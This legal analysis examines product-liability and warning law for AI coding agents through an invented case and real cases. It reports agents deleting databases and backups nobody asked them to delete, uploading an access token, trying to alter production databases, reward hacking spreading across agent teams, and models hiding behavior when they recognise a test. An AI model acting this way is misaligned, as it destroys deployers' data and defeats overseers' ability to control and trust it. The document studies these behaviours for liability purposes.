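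The theory will probably fail. Like Ramakrishnan, a court would probably object that every copy of the model shares the flaw. That objection isn't quite complete, because every bottle in a contaminated batch of medicine can be defective. But the contaminated batch departs from a formula that the drugmaker's other batches match. No developer has shown that a model follows its specification in every situation, so the specification is more of a goal than a blueprint. The theory would also punish a developer for setting its model a high standard, while a developer that published no specification would escape liability.

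The document is more useful in an ordinary design claim. If it tells the agent not to delete data without permission, the developer can hardly argue that unrequested deletions are a benefit of the design. The jury then has to consider only what the developer would have had to spend or give up to prevent them.

### The malfunction doctrine

Many states already accept a product's obvious malfunction as evidence of a defect. Negligence law has a similar rule, *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets jurors infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness ordinarily causes. Ramakrishnan proposes a version for AI models. A claimant would have to show that the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or that it violated a clear expectation of safety. The case would then go to the jury without further proof that the developer was careless, though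 the jury could still find for the developer. Ramakrishnan also considers a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care.

One reason for this proposal to change negligence law is that claimants may struggle to find experts. Many people who understand how leading models are trained have worked for the developers and may still own shares in them. Outside evaluators depend on the developers for access to the models.

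The other reason is that a flagrant malfunction is evidence of fault. According to Ramakrishnan, the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed the tendency or knew about it and released the model anyway. A system card that reports the tendency points to the second explanation. The doctrine would therefore help the deployer in the invented case less than it would help someone harmed by a model whose developer had published nothing.

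The inference of carelessness can be weak for less flagrant failures, because careful developers have accidents too. Even with the safer recipe, the invented agent would take about 63 destructive actions a month. Suppose half of all comparable agents use the safer recipe, customers use every agent equally, and omitting the recipe is careless. The careless developers' agents would then cause 80% of the destructive actions, and jurors could reasonably infer carelessness from any one of them. If nine in ten agents used the recipe, that share would be only 31%. Courts would therefore need to know how common the safer recipe is before they could trust the inference.

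Ramakrishnan would also widen the developer's duty of care to cover some purely financial losses. If an agent repeatedly enters a company's database and damages nothing, but the company spends heavily on finding out what happened, tort law generally gives the company no remedy. Under the proposal, developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Ramakrishnan finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), where New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim over an employee's fraud. The losses were purely financial, but the employer knew or should have known from the employee's past behavior that he might commit fraud. A system card could provide similar evidence about a model's past behavior. Such a duty might also help the deployer if a court decides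 that deleted data isn't property.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant may not assert that an AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the Civil Code as section 1714.46 from January 2026, and it applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). According to an analysis by the California Legislature, defendants might otherwise argue that a system's independence absolved them. Because the ban covers deployers as well as developers, neither company in the invented case could answer the deployer's customers by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

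Mondaq calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The section expressly preserves every other affirmative defense, evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence of someone else's fault. The developer could still argue that the safer recipe would not have prevented this deletion, or that the deployer should never have given the agent access to a live database. It could also argue that the deletion was unforeseeable, though its own published rates would make that hard to believe. The section also does not settle how much of the loss each company should bear. Yao observes that the law rules out autonomy as an excuse but does not specify how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design.

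Courts will have to decide how the section applies to a developer's reply that nobody specified the behavior. If the developer means that the decision was the agent's own and not the company's responsibility, the section bars the argument. If the developer means that it could not have predicted the deletion or designed a safer agent, the evidence is probably still admissible. The same engineer's testimony could be offered for either purpose, so a judge may have to tell the jury which use is allowed. The section makes little difference to the risk-utility test, under which an agent's autonomy never excused an unsafe design.

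## Can a developer defend itself by saying that nobody knows how to fix the problem?

Even with the safer recipe, the agent in the invented case would take about 63 unrequested destructive actions a month, and the developer may not know how to train those away. That lack of knowledge can be a complete defense to an American design claim, but only if no other practicable precaution would have prevented the loss. It is not a defense to a claim that the developer failed to warn. In Europe, the defense based on the limits of scientific knowledge probably doesn't cover it.

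There is a legal difference between not knowing that a risk exists and knowing of a risk without being able to remove it. A drug company that has never heard of a side effect is in the first situation. A blood bank is in the second if it knows that some of its blood carries a virus but can't tell which bags. Like the blood bank, a developer that publishes how often its model makes deletions nobody requested knows of the risk, even if it can't remove it.

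### The state-of-the-art defense

American lawyers use the phrase "state of the art" for two arguments. In a failure-to-warn claim, the maker argues that nobody could have known of the danger when it sold the product. In a design claim, it argues that nobody had a safer practicable design.

In the best-known dispute about warnings, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), workers claimed before the New Jersey Supreme Court that asbestos had made them ill, some after exposure dating back to the 1930s. The manufacturers argued that until the 1960s nobody knew that the low concentrations these workers breathed were dangerous. The court assumed that this was true and still rejected the defense. It reasoned that a product's price should cover the injuries the product causes, and that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered in some past year. It added that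 the state of knowledge depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research. This last reason applies strongly to AI, because developers do much of the research on their own models' tendencies.

Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court confined its *Beshada* ruling to the circumstances of that case and held that a manufacturer generally has to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about. But it required the manufacturer to prove that the information was not reasonably available. Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned gray after she took the antibiotic Declomycin as a small child, from 1960 to 1963. The company had told the federal drug regulator in November 1962 that drugs of this type could discolor children's teeth, yet it sold Declomycin without a warning until December 1963. The court found that the company actually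 knew of the danger by the end of 1962, so it would be responsible at least for any worsening of the discoloration after that point.

Other states have mostly followed *Feldman*. In 1991, California's supreme court allowed asbestos manufacturers to argue that the danger had been unknowable, and Massachusetts abandoned its version of the *Beshada* rule in 1998. *Beshada* still applies to asbestos cases in New Jersey, where an opinion that New Jersey Courts published in 2020 restates its rule.

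This split concerns dangers that nobody could have known about, so it doesn't matter for a tendency the developer has published. The developer in the invented case would lose the argument about warnings under either decision. The choice between the two decisions matters more for tendencies that no card mentions.

The developer has a better argument against a design claim. According to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, a New Jersey manufacturer that met the technological state of the art at the time of sale has an absolute defense to a design claim, but not to a warning claim. The model jury instruction in New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-4* refers to a "practical and technically feasible alternative design" that would have prevented the injury without substantially impairing the product's intended functions. If no such design existed, the developer defeats the design claim even if it knew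 the risk well.

### Does a fix have to change the model?

When developers say that nobody knows how to fix a tendency, they usually mean that nobody knows how to train it away. But customers buy a model together with software that controls what it can do, and a change to that software can also be an alternative design. For example, the software could hold every deletion until a person approves it. If the 63 remaining actions are all deletions and users catch 80% of them, about 13 would get through. If users approve most requests without reading them and catch only 40%, about 38 would.

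A confirmation step does impair an agent that customers buy to work unattended overnight. A better alternative for that agent may be to make deletions reversible, for example by keeping a copy of deleted data for 30 days. The agent would still delete things it shouldn't, but the deployer could restore the database the next morning. Engineers could build this without understanding why the agent deletes things. Keeping copies wouldn't help with payments or emails, which are hard to take back, but a spending limit or a delay before sending might.

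The developer may reply that the deployer built the surrounding software and should have added these protections. That reply is fairly strong if the developer sold only access to the model, but weak if it sold a finished coding agent and chose its default permissions. Even a developer that sells only access can release the model more narrowly, for example by barring unattended work on live systems until it has better evidence of safety. A court would still have to decide whether this restriction impairs the model's intended function, so the parties will argue about how to define that function. A narrower release leaves most of the function intact if it is defined as "writing and repairing code", but removes most of it if it is defined as "doing a programmer's job without supervision".

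Claimants will find it harder to argue that the developer should have released nothing. *Beshada* described two kinds of unsafe product: those that do more harm than good, and those that do more good than harm but lack some feasible safety measure. Not releasing the product makes sense as a remedy only for the first kind. New Jersey's legislature has since restricted that argument to egregiously unsafe products with little or no usefulness, and a good coding agent would not qualify. Claimants could more plausibly propose the developer's previous model as the alternative.

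### Unavoidably unsafe products

A developer could also rely on comment k, a note to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It protects sellers of products that are "quite incapable of being made safe for their intended and ordinary use". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause very serious harm, but doctors rightly gave it because rabies was fatal. Such a product is not defective if the seller prepares it properly and gives proper directions and warnings. Unlike *Feldman*'s rule on unknowable dangers, comment k covers risks that the seller knows about, so it seems to fit a published tendency.

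An agent with wide permissions would probably not qualify. Its developer would have to show that the agent could not be made safe for its intended use, and making deletions reversible or narrowing its permissions would usually make it much safer. The benefit also has to justify the remaining danger. A patient bitten by a rabid dog risked death without the rabies vaccine, but a business that doesn't give an agent access to its live database can have a programmer do the work. An agent that found treatments for a fatal disease and needed broad access to do so would have a better claim.

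Comment k also mentions new or experimental drugs whose safety nobody can yet assure because there hasn't been time to gain enough experience with them. Developers could compare a newly released model to such a drug. The comparison is weaker if the developer chose to release the model after a few weeks of testing and another month might have revealed the problem.

In *Feldman*, the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to treat every prescription drug as unavoidably unsafe and required courts to decide case by case. It also held that comment k does not protect a manufacturer that fails to properly warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. In the invented case, the developer would therefore have to show that its system card adequately warned the people at risk. Bystanders, who have not chosen to use the agent, are the hardest to warn.

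### The development-risk defense in Europe

Under Article 11 of Directive 2024/2853, the European Union's new product liability law, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The relevant time is when the product was placed on the market or put into service, or the period in which it was within the manufacturer's control. That wording does not excuse a manufacturer that discovered the defect but couldn't fix it.

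Article 18 lets member states depart from the defense. They may keep existing national rules that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. They may also introduce new ones, but only for specific categories of products, and the new rules must be proportionate and serve the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg had removed the defense under the 1985 directive. A state could now try to remove it for AI agents, after notifying the European Commission.

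The 1985 directive defined the defense in similar terms, so decisions about it are still a useful guide. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), which legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* reproduces, the Commission complained that Britain had made the defense easier to use by asking what a producer of similar goods might be expected to discover. The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint because British courts could still interpret their statute to match the directive. But it interpreted the directive strictly, judging producers against the most advanced knowledge at the time, even if no company in the industry used it, provided that it was accessible. The court's Advocate General gave the example of a scientist in Manchuria whose research was published only in Chinese in a local journal, which a European producer could not be expected to find.

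A system card published in English on the internet is accessible, so one developer's card could defeat another developer's defense. For example, once Anthropic reported that some training environments had inadvertently rewarded its model for guessing credentials, every other developer could know to look for the same problem. A rival's unpublished test results are much more like the Manchurian journal. A developer's own unpublished results are accessible to that developer, so they should presumably count against it, although the court did not address that situation.

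### Infected blood

The closest decision to a case about a published tendency is the English case *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). The Queen's Bench Division of the High Court decided claims by 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products. About one bag of blood in 100 carried the infection. Doctors knew of the risk, but at first nobody had identified the virus, and then for a time there was no test for it. The blood authorities argued that they could not have discovered the defect in any particular bag.

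Mr Justice Burton held that the defense did not apply. Once a risk is known, he reasoned, a producer that continues to supply the product does so at its own risk, even if it can't tell which items are dangerous. He also found that infection in individual donations became discoverable only in March 1990, so on the authorities' reading the defense would have covered infections before then. The developer in the invented case has the same problem as the blood authorities. It knows that about one session in 20,000 will include a destructive action, but it doesn't know which ones.

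Burton's ruling is persuasive but doesn't bind courts in the EU. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 1995, in a case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack that seven inspections had missed. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defense in the case of a patient infected with HIV through blood from a donor whose infection was too recent for the usual test to detect. The Queen's Bench Division doubted that the Dutch court had heard argument on known risks. Burton's reading also fits the purpose of the defense better, since a producer that knows how often a harm occurs can insure against it or include the cost in its price.

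Later English judges disagreed with Burton's separate view that a court must decide whether a product is defective without considering whether its maker could have avoided the danger. Burton did accept that a product with a known risk may not be defective if the public fully understands and accepts that risk. Doctors' knowledge of the risk was not enough, because they had mostly not told their patients. Disclosing a risk in a system card that only specialists read could be insufficient for the same reason.

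### A known tendency in an unfamiliar form

Developers have their best case when they knew of a tendency in general but it appeared in a form that no test could have shown. Suppose the invented developer's card reports unrequested deletions by single agents. A deployer then runs 200 copies together, and they begin to destroy one another's backups to free up space, which no researcher has seen agents do. The developer would argue that this is a new defect, and the deployer would argue that it is another example of the unrequested deletions reported in the card.

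The result depends on how broadly the court describes the defect. *A v National Blood Authority* favors the deployer, because knowledge of the harm was enough in that case, even without knowledge of its mechanism. Doctors knew that transfusions could cause this kind of hepatitis before anyone had identified the virus. But the defense would be worthless if a court treated the common knowledge that AI agents sometimes do unexpected things as knowledge of every later defect. A sensible test would be whether the published finding gave a competent tester a reason to look for the new form of the defect. For example, a finding that single agents delete backups is a reason to test several agents together, but not much of a reason to test whether they sign contracts that nobody approved.

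An Australian case gives developers some support. In *Graham Barclay Oysters v Ryan* (2000), the Federal Court of Australia accepted a similar defense from sellers of oysters that carried hepatitis A. Everyone knew that oysters could carry the virus, but nobody could have detected it in those oysters before they were sold. Burton thought the Australian statute's wording favored the sellers more than the directive's did, and he doubted that anyone had argued the point about known risks.

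The developer would also have to prove that no available test could have revealed the behavior, which is much harder than proving that it ran no such test. Vaid's 2026 experiments showed that reward hacking spreads through teams of agents, so a developer could hardly call that behavior undiscoverable now. A developer that hosts its model and has permission to monitor customers' sessions can also look for the behavior in ordinary use, so it could less easily argue that the behavior was undiscoverable because the model hides it whenever it recognizes a test.

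Even if the defense succeeds, it may not remain available for long. Burton accepted that an unknown problem might qualify for protection "once", and that the protection ends when accessible information reveals the problem. The defense might therefore defeat a claim by the first deployer whose backups vanished, but the developer would have great difficulty using it against the next deployer once a report of the incident was available.

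### Should liability depend on care at all?

Hawthorne's question about negligence concerns harm that even a careful developer can't prevent. A developer may still be negligent for releasing an agent if that harm is large compared with the agent's benefit. But negligence law doesn't cover such harm when the agent is worth releasing.

Strict liability for all such harm would close this gap. In the invented case, if the average loss is $20,000, the 63 or so actions that remain with the safer recipe cost about $1.25 million a month, or 25 cents for each of the 5 million sessions. A few unlucky deployers and their customers bear the whole amount under negligence, whereas a strictly liable developer could spread it by adding 25 cents to the price of a session. The developer would also save money every time its researchers found a way to prevent another deletion. The main drawback is that deployers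 would have less reason to keep backups, although courts could reduce the damages awarded to those that didn't.

American law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists the factors courts consider, including the size of the risk, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how socially valuable and how common the activity is. If a developer argues that no amount of care could have prevented the deletion, it strengthens the claimant's position on the second factor. If it argues instead that care works well, the claimant will ask why it didn't take more care.

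Courts are still unlikely to treat the use of a coding agent as an abnormally dangerous activity, like the use of explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities and typically don't apply the rule to objects that have left the maker's control. The second obstacle is weaker for a hosted agent, which arguably never leaves the developer's control. But the Restatement (Third) requires a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and a deployer that keeps good backups can avoid most of the damage from a deleted database. The rule would be a better fit for an agent that breaks into strangers' computers, since the victims may have no comparable way to protect themselves, though a court would still have to treat the damage as physical harm.

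## What must a warning about an agent's tendencies say, and who must receive it?

A developer that can't train a tendency away may still have to warn people about it. Section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third)'s volume on product liability treats a product as defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them. Liability therefore depends on whether the seller acted reasonably (Reed Smith, 1998). A seller generally doesn't have to warn about obvious dangers. Most people know that AI agents make mistakes, but the developer in the invented case also knows how often its agent deletes data unasked and in what kind of session, which is much less obvious.

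### What makes a warning adequate

In *Pavlides v. Galveston Yacht Basin* (1984), a case about a capsized boat, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit asked whether a warning was likely to catch the user's attention, fairly indicated the specific risk, and was as forceful as the risk justified. The user must also receive the warning in time to act on it.

A company's marketing can undo an adequate warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), California's supreme court let a jury find that a drug company had promoted an antibiotic so heavily that doctors disregarded its printed warnings. A developer that advertises an agent as safe to run unattended overnight similarly risks undoing its own warnings.

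Too many warnings may desensitize or confuse users, as Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out. This is a reason not to demand one for every danger, even though warnings cost almost nothing to add. The problem is particularly relevant to coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some users turn off approval prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

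### System cards, documentation and screens

A system card can run to hundreds of pages, and a programmer who clicks "allow" has probably never opened it. Even if the card describes the risk precisely, it fails the first part of the *Pavlides* test because it is unlikely to catch the programmer's attention. The card is more useful to the claimant as evidence of what the developer could have put on the screen.

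Product documentation reaches the user more directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that skips nearly all permission prompts. On the documentation page *permission modes*, Anthropic tells customers to use this mode only "in isolated environments" and warns that it offers "no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions". The first time someone starts an interactive session with the mode enabled, a dialog asks the user to accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks. Later sessions skip the dialog, so it is a weak reminder, whatever contractual effect the user's acceptance has.

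Most new Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic warns, in milder terms, that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

As of June 2026, OpenAI's documentation for its Codex agents, *Agent approvals & security*, marks the setting that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts as "Elevated Risk" and "not recommended". OpenAI advises anyone who wants full access without prompts to "use caution before doing so".

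These warnings are fairly prominent. To turn off Codex's protections, a user can type an option that begins with "dangerously bypass", although OpenAI also offers the shorter "yolo". But the warnings are not very specific, since "unintended actions" could mean a badly named file or a destroyed database. OpenAI explains the danger mostly as prompt injection, an attack by an outsider, even though it had already published several sets of test results on its agents' own destructive actions.

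Anthropic has been more specific elsewhere. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering blog post, describes agents that deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeager behavior and refers readers to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Two of these examples would easily fit in the dialog where users are asked to accept responsibility.

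Anthropic's warning about one optional setting is a possible example. The setting removes the last prompt before the agent deletes something as important as the user's home directory. Anthropic tells users that they would "lose a safety prompt for destructive deletes", names a command that could then run without asking them, and advises them to use the setting only where losing everything would be acceptable. Users learn what could go wrong and how to avoid it, but not how often it happens.

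Anthropic's marketing is mostly consistent with these warnings. The launch post *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents auto mode as a response to the complaint that users can't "kick off a large task and walk away". A claimant could argue that this invites people to stop watching, but the argument is weaker than it was in *Stevens* because Anthropic warns in the same passage that skipping permissions altogether can have destructive results.

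The approval prompt is the last chance to warn the user, but it is often a poor warning. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that these prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. The law firm McCarter & English advises companies that the clarity of on-screen messages and confirmations is highly important in failure-to-warn claims, and that "paper" solutions such as online use policies may not be enough.

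### Who has to be told

The deployer is usually the best party to warn because it decides what the agent can access. Warning its managers may be more useful than warning the employee who uses the agent, since managers can order backups and block the agent from live systems. The employee still needs to know which of the agent's requests to refuse.

Nobody can warn a bystander, because nobody knows in advance whose server an agent will break into. In many states, the bystander can still argue that a proper warning to the deployer would have prevented the harm. That argument fails if the deployer would have ignored the warning. The deployer in the hypothetical case could tell its customers about the agent, but the customers could do little except keep their own copies of their records.

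Three rules sometimes let a seller warn somebody other than the person who gets hurt, or warn nobody at all.

The learned-intermediary rule lets a drugmaker warn the prescribing doctor instead of the patient, because the patient can't get the drug without a doctor, who weighs the risks for that patient. A developer that sells a coding tool directly to programmers has no such intermediary. On an enterprise platform, the customer's IT department may approve the agent, but it decides once for thousands of sessions instead of assessing each job as a doctor assesses each patient. The rule fits better when a lawyer or doctor reviews an AI system's work before anyone relies on it. Yao would accept a warning to the professional in such cases, unless the system doesn't show the professional the necessary information about uncertainty and sources.

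The rule has limits even for drugs. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's highest court refused to apply it to a company that had advertised a contraceptive directly to patients, and AI developers regularly advertise directly to users.

The sophisticated-user rule excuses a seller from warning people who already know the danger or should know it because of their training. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), California's supreme court applied the rule against a certified air-conditioning technician who said he was harmed by the gas that forms when refrigerant is heated. Technicians could be expected to know about that gas.

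A developer could argue that professional programmers know about agents in the same way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and found that 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving them. But this knowledge is general and may not include deletions. A programmer's training doesn't cover how often a model released last month deletes databases, which the developer learned from its own tests. The argument would be stronger if the tendency had been widely reported for a year, or if the user were an enterprise customer that had tested the agent itself.

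The bulk-supplier rule began with materials such as chemicals and sand, which a supplier delivers by the truckload and can't label for each worker who handles them. The supplier may rely on the buyer to pass on the warning if that is reasonable. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's supreme court required a supplier to warn the buyer or to sell to one that knew or should have known of the danger. The supplier also had to actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the people at risk. The asbestos supplier in that case had not shown such reliance, even though its customer, Johns-Manville, knew a great deal about asbestos.

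This rule is the closest match for a developer that sells access to its model to an enterprise platform, since the platform designs the screens that employees see. But the developer has more control than a chemical company does, because it can require the platform to display a warning and can train the model to describe a deletion and ask before carrying it out. The developer would also have to give the platform its specific findings, such as the deletion rate, so that the platform could pass them on. The rule doesn't help a developer that sells its own coding tool, because that developer designs the screens itself.

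### Why a warning doesn't excuse an unsafe design

Comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third) says that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". A seller that can reasonably remove a risk generally has to do so instead of warning about it. The comment gives the example of a worker who loses his balance on a moving garbage truck and catches his foot in the machinery. The truck carried a warning in large red letters, but a worker who is falling can't obey it, so he may still argue that the truck needed a guard.

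Roberto Martinez's case was harder because he could have followed the warning. He was mounting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded. A label on the tire warned of this danger, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air, and he ignored all of its instructions. Martinez said he believed the rim was the right size. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a majority of the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict in his favor. Competitors had adopted a stronger wire for the tire's inner edge years before Goodrich made this tire, and Goodrich began using it in some tires the year after. One of Goodrich's engineers agreed at trial that people may not see a warning but will always encounter the design.

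The deployer in the invented case could make the same argument about the safer training recipe or reversible deletions. The warning would still matter, because the Texas Supreme Court treated it as one factor in deciding whether the design was reasonably safe. Suppose a good warning led deployers to prevent half of the destructive actions. The recipe would then save $1.9 million a month instead of $3.75 million, and would be justified only if a completed session was worth less than $12.50 instead of $25. A developer that wants credit for this reduction has to show that people heed the warning.

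### Tendencies discovered after release

Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) can require a seller to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale. The duty applies only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk, and the risk is great enough to justify the burden of a warning. The seller must also be able to identify the people who need the warning, reach them effectively, and reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk. Those people must be able to act on the warning. Not every state has adopted this duty.

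Suppose the hypothetical developer discovers the deletions three months after release. It has its customers' email addresses, and customers can withdraw the agent's deletion permission within minutes. If five deletions a month each cost $400,000, the losses come to $2 million a month. An email that prevented one loss in 20 would save $100,000 a month, far more than it costs to send. The developer could reasonably decide not to email customers about every minor finding, since they might stop reading the warnings.

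A developer that hosts its model may owe the ordinary duty to warn anyway, if courts treat each session as a new supply of the product. Section 10 matters more when customers have downloaded the model. The developer may not know who they are, but it can post a notice where they downloaded the model. A seller can also take on a duty by its own conduct, for example by promising safety notices that customers come to rely on.

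A duty to warn does not by itself create a duty to recall. Under section 11, a seller generally has to recall a product only if the government orders it to, although a seller that starts a recall voluntarily must carry it out with reasonable care. If the developer hosts the model and could simply withdraw it, a claimant might still argue that continuing to offer it was negligent.

### Would a better warning have changed anything?

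Some states presume that users would have heeded an adequate warning, which makes it easier to prove that a missing warning caused the harm. This heeding presumption grew out of a comment to the Restatement (Second) that let a seller who gave a warning assume that users would read and follow it. Courts reasoned that a user who received no adequate warning should benefit from the same assumption. Texas recognized the presumption in *Technical Chemical v. Jacobs* (1972). New Jersey adopted it in *Coffman v. Keene* (1993), largely to encourage manufacturers to warn. A California appeals court declined to apply it in 2010.

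A developer can rebut the presumption. The Texas court in *Jacobs* suggested that a seller might do this by showing that the user was illiterate, intoxicated or lax in judgment. Developers may have good evidence of laxity, since an agent's log can record that a user approved 200 requests in a row, each within a second of seeing it.

Research on users gives developers some support. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The share was 70% among those who knew of incidents or worrying practices and 43% among the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect a general warning to change behavior. It doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless, since confident users may both follow the news more closely and check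 less.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, who could choose several answers. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they had grown less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the share who read carefully may be lower than reported. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, but that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval.

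The same survey also contains the claimant's best evidence. About 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 69% said they were less likely to grant permission to delete files. A prompt that makes the loss of data obvious may therefore work much better than a general warning.

Even a clear prompt has limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted seven actions they had not requested. One group could set standing rules to allow an action, forbid it or ask each time, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Participants in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Some may have found the extra actions useful, and nobody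 lost real data. Still, the result suggests that asking people repeatedly is a poor way to stop an agent from overreaching.

A survey can't show whether a particular deployer would have heeded a warning. But the evidence suggests that claimants should focus on warnings that require one decision, such as whether to give the agent access to a live database, because a deployer has to heed such a warning only once, while an employee has to stay alert through every prompt. Herbosch adds that complexity limits how well developers can explain an AI system's risks, and sees this as a reason to hold developers more accountable when they can't inform users adequately. That reason is weaker for deletions, which are easy to describe.

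### Two warnings for the invented case

Claimants generally don't have to draft the warning they wish they had received, though doing so helps. Henderson and Twerski, the reporters for the Restatement (Third), have proposed requiring claimants to offer a "reasonable alternative warning", according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship.

Suppose the invented developer had shown this message when the deployer first opened the agent: "AI can make mistakes. Please review the agent's actions." This warning would probably be inadequate, because it doesn't indicate that the agent might destroy a database, and reviewing the agent's actions is little protection if it works overnight. The rates in the system card don't make the warning adequate if nothing directs the deployer to them.

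A better warning would appear when the deployer connects the agent to a live database. If most of the developer's test sessions designed to provoke destructive actions were cleanup jobs, it might read: "This agent sometimes deletes data that nobody asked it to delete. In our tests, it took unrequested destructive actions in about 1 in 20,000 ordinary sessions and 1 in 250 sessions designed to provoke them, most of which were cleanup jobs. Before you continue, remove its permission to delete, and keep a backup that it can't reach." The deployer would learn what could happen and which jobs are riskiest in time to act.

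If the deployer chose to allow deletions anyway, each approval request should describe the effect and not just the command, such as "This will permanently delete the live customer database. You did not ask for this." If an employee approved that request, the developer would have a good defense to a failure-to-warn claim but a weaker one to a design claim, because software that can identify an unrequested deletion of a live database could also block it by default.

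## Could drug labeling be a model for disclosing AI tendencies?

A federal rule specifies what the label of an American prescription drug must contain, in what order, and when the company must add a new warning. No equivalent rule exists for AI agents. The drug rule would be a good model for what developers should disclose and how quickly. But the rates on an agent's label would be less reliable than those on a drug's, because they depend heavily on what each customer lets the agent do. And if a government agency approved the label, people harmed by an agent might lose the right to sue over missing warnings.

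### What a drug label contains

A drug's label is a long document for doctors and pharmacists, not the sticker on the bottle. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it along with the drug. FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006) explained that labels had grown so long and complex that doctors struggled to find key information. System cards have the same problem. Drug labels now open with a summary called Highlights, which includes recent major changes and the date of the latest revision.

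The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 201.57* (2017) sets out the detailed requirements for drug labels. The FDA can require a boxed warning for the most serious dangers, particularly risks of death or serious injury. The agency ordinarily bases the warning on clinical data, but serious toxicity in animals can be enough. Another section of the label lists contraindications, situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. That section covers only known hazards, which would exclude the hypothetical dangers common in securities filings.

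A drug label's warnings and precautions section covers serious reactions, even infrequent ones, and how to prevent and respond to them. The company must add a warning "as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug, even if nobody has definitely established that the drug causes the harm. Under this standard, a developer would have to warn once it had reasonable evidence that its agent deletes databases, even if it didn't yet understand why. The agent's log may provide that evidence after a single incident.

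The adverse reactions section gives rates from clinical trials. The company must state how many people took the drug and, where possible, give the rate for a comparison group, such as patients on a placebo. If it can't reliably determine comparative rates, it groups reactions into frequency ranges, such as less than 1 in 100 or less than 1 in 500. Reactions reported after the drug's release go in a separate list. For most drugs, any claim to be safer than a rival needs support from well-controlled studies.

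The American rule doesn't define standard frequency bands, but European labels use five. A reaction is very common if it affects at least 1 patient in 10, common down to 1 in 100, uncommon down to 1 in 1,000, rare down to 1 in 10,000, and very rare below that.

### When new evidence appears

A drug company usually needs the FDA's approval before it changes a label. The main exception is in section 314.70 of the eCFR, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application). A company that acquires new information about a danger can strengthen the warning and use the new label as soon as the FDA receives notice of the change. It must also promptly correct its advertising to match. FDA (2008) issued a rule limiting this exception to newly acquired information with sufficient evidence of a causal association, which discourages companies from filling labels with speculative dangers.

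Some of that information comes from adverse-event reports. Companies must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. These reports can reveal dangers that trials missed. If a reaction affects 1 patient in 20,000, there is about an 86% chance that a trial of 3,000 patients will have no cases. But the reports can't establish how often a reaction occurs, because many reactions go unreported, the drug may not have caused the reported ones, and the reports don't show how many people took it.

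### How an approved label affects a lawsuit

Tort claims arise mostly under state law, and federal law preempts, or overrides, state law that conflicts with it. Drugmakers have therefore argued that a federally approved label protects them from claims that their warnings were inadequate.

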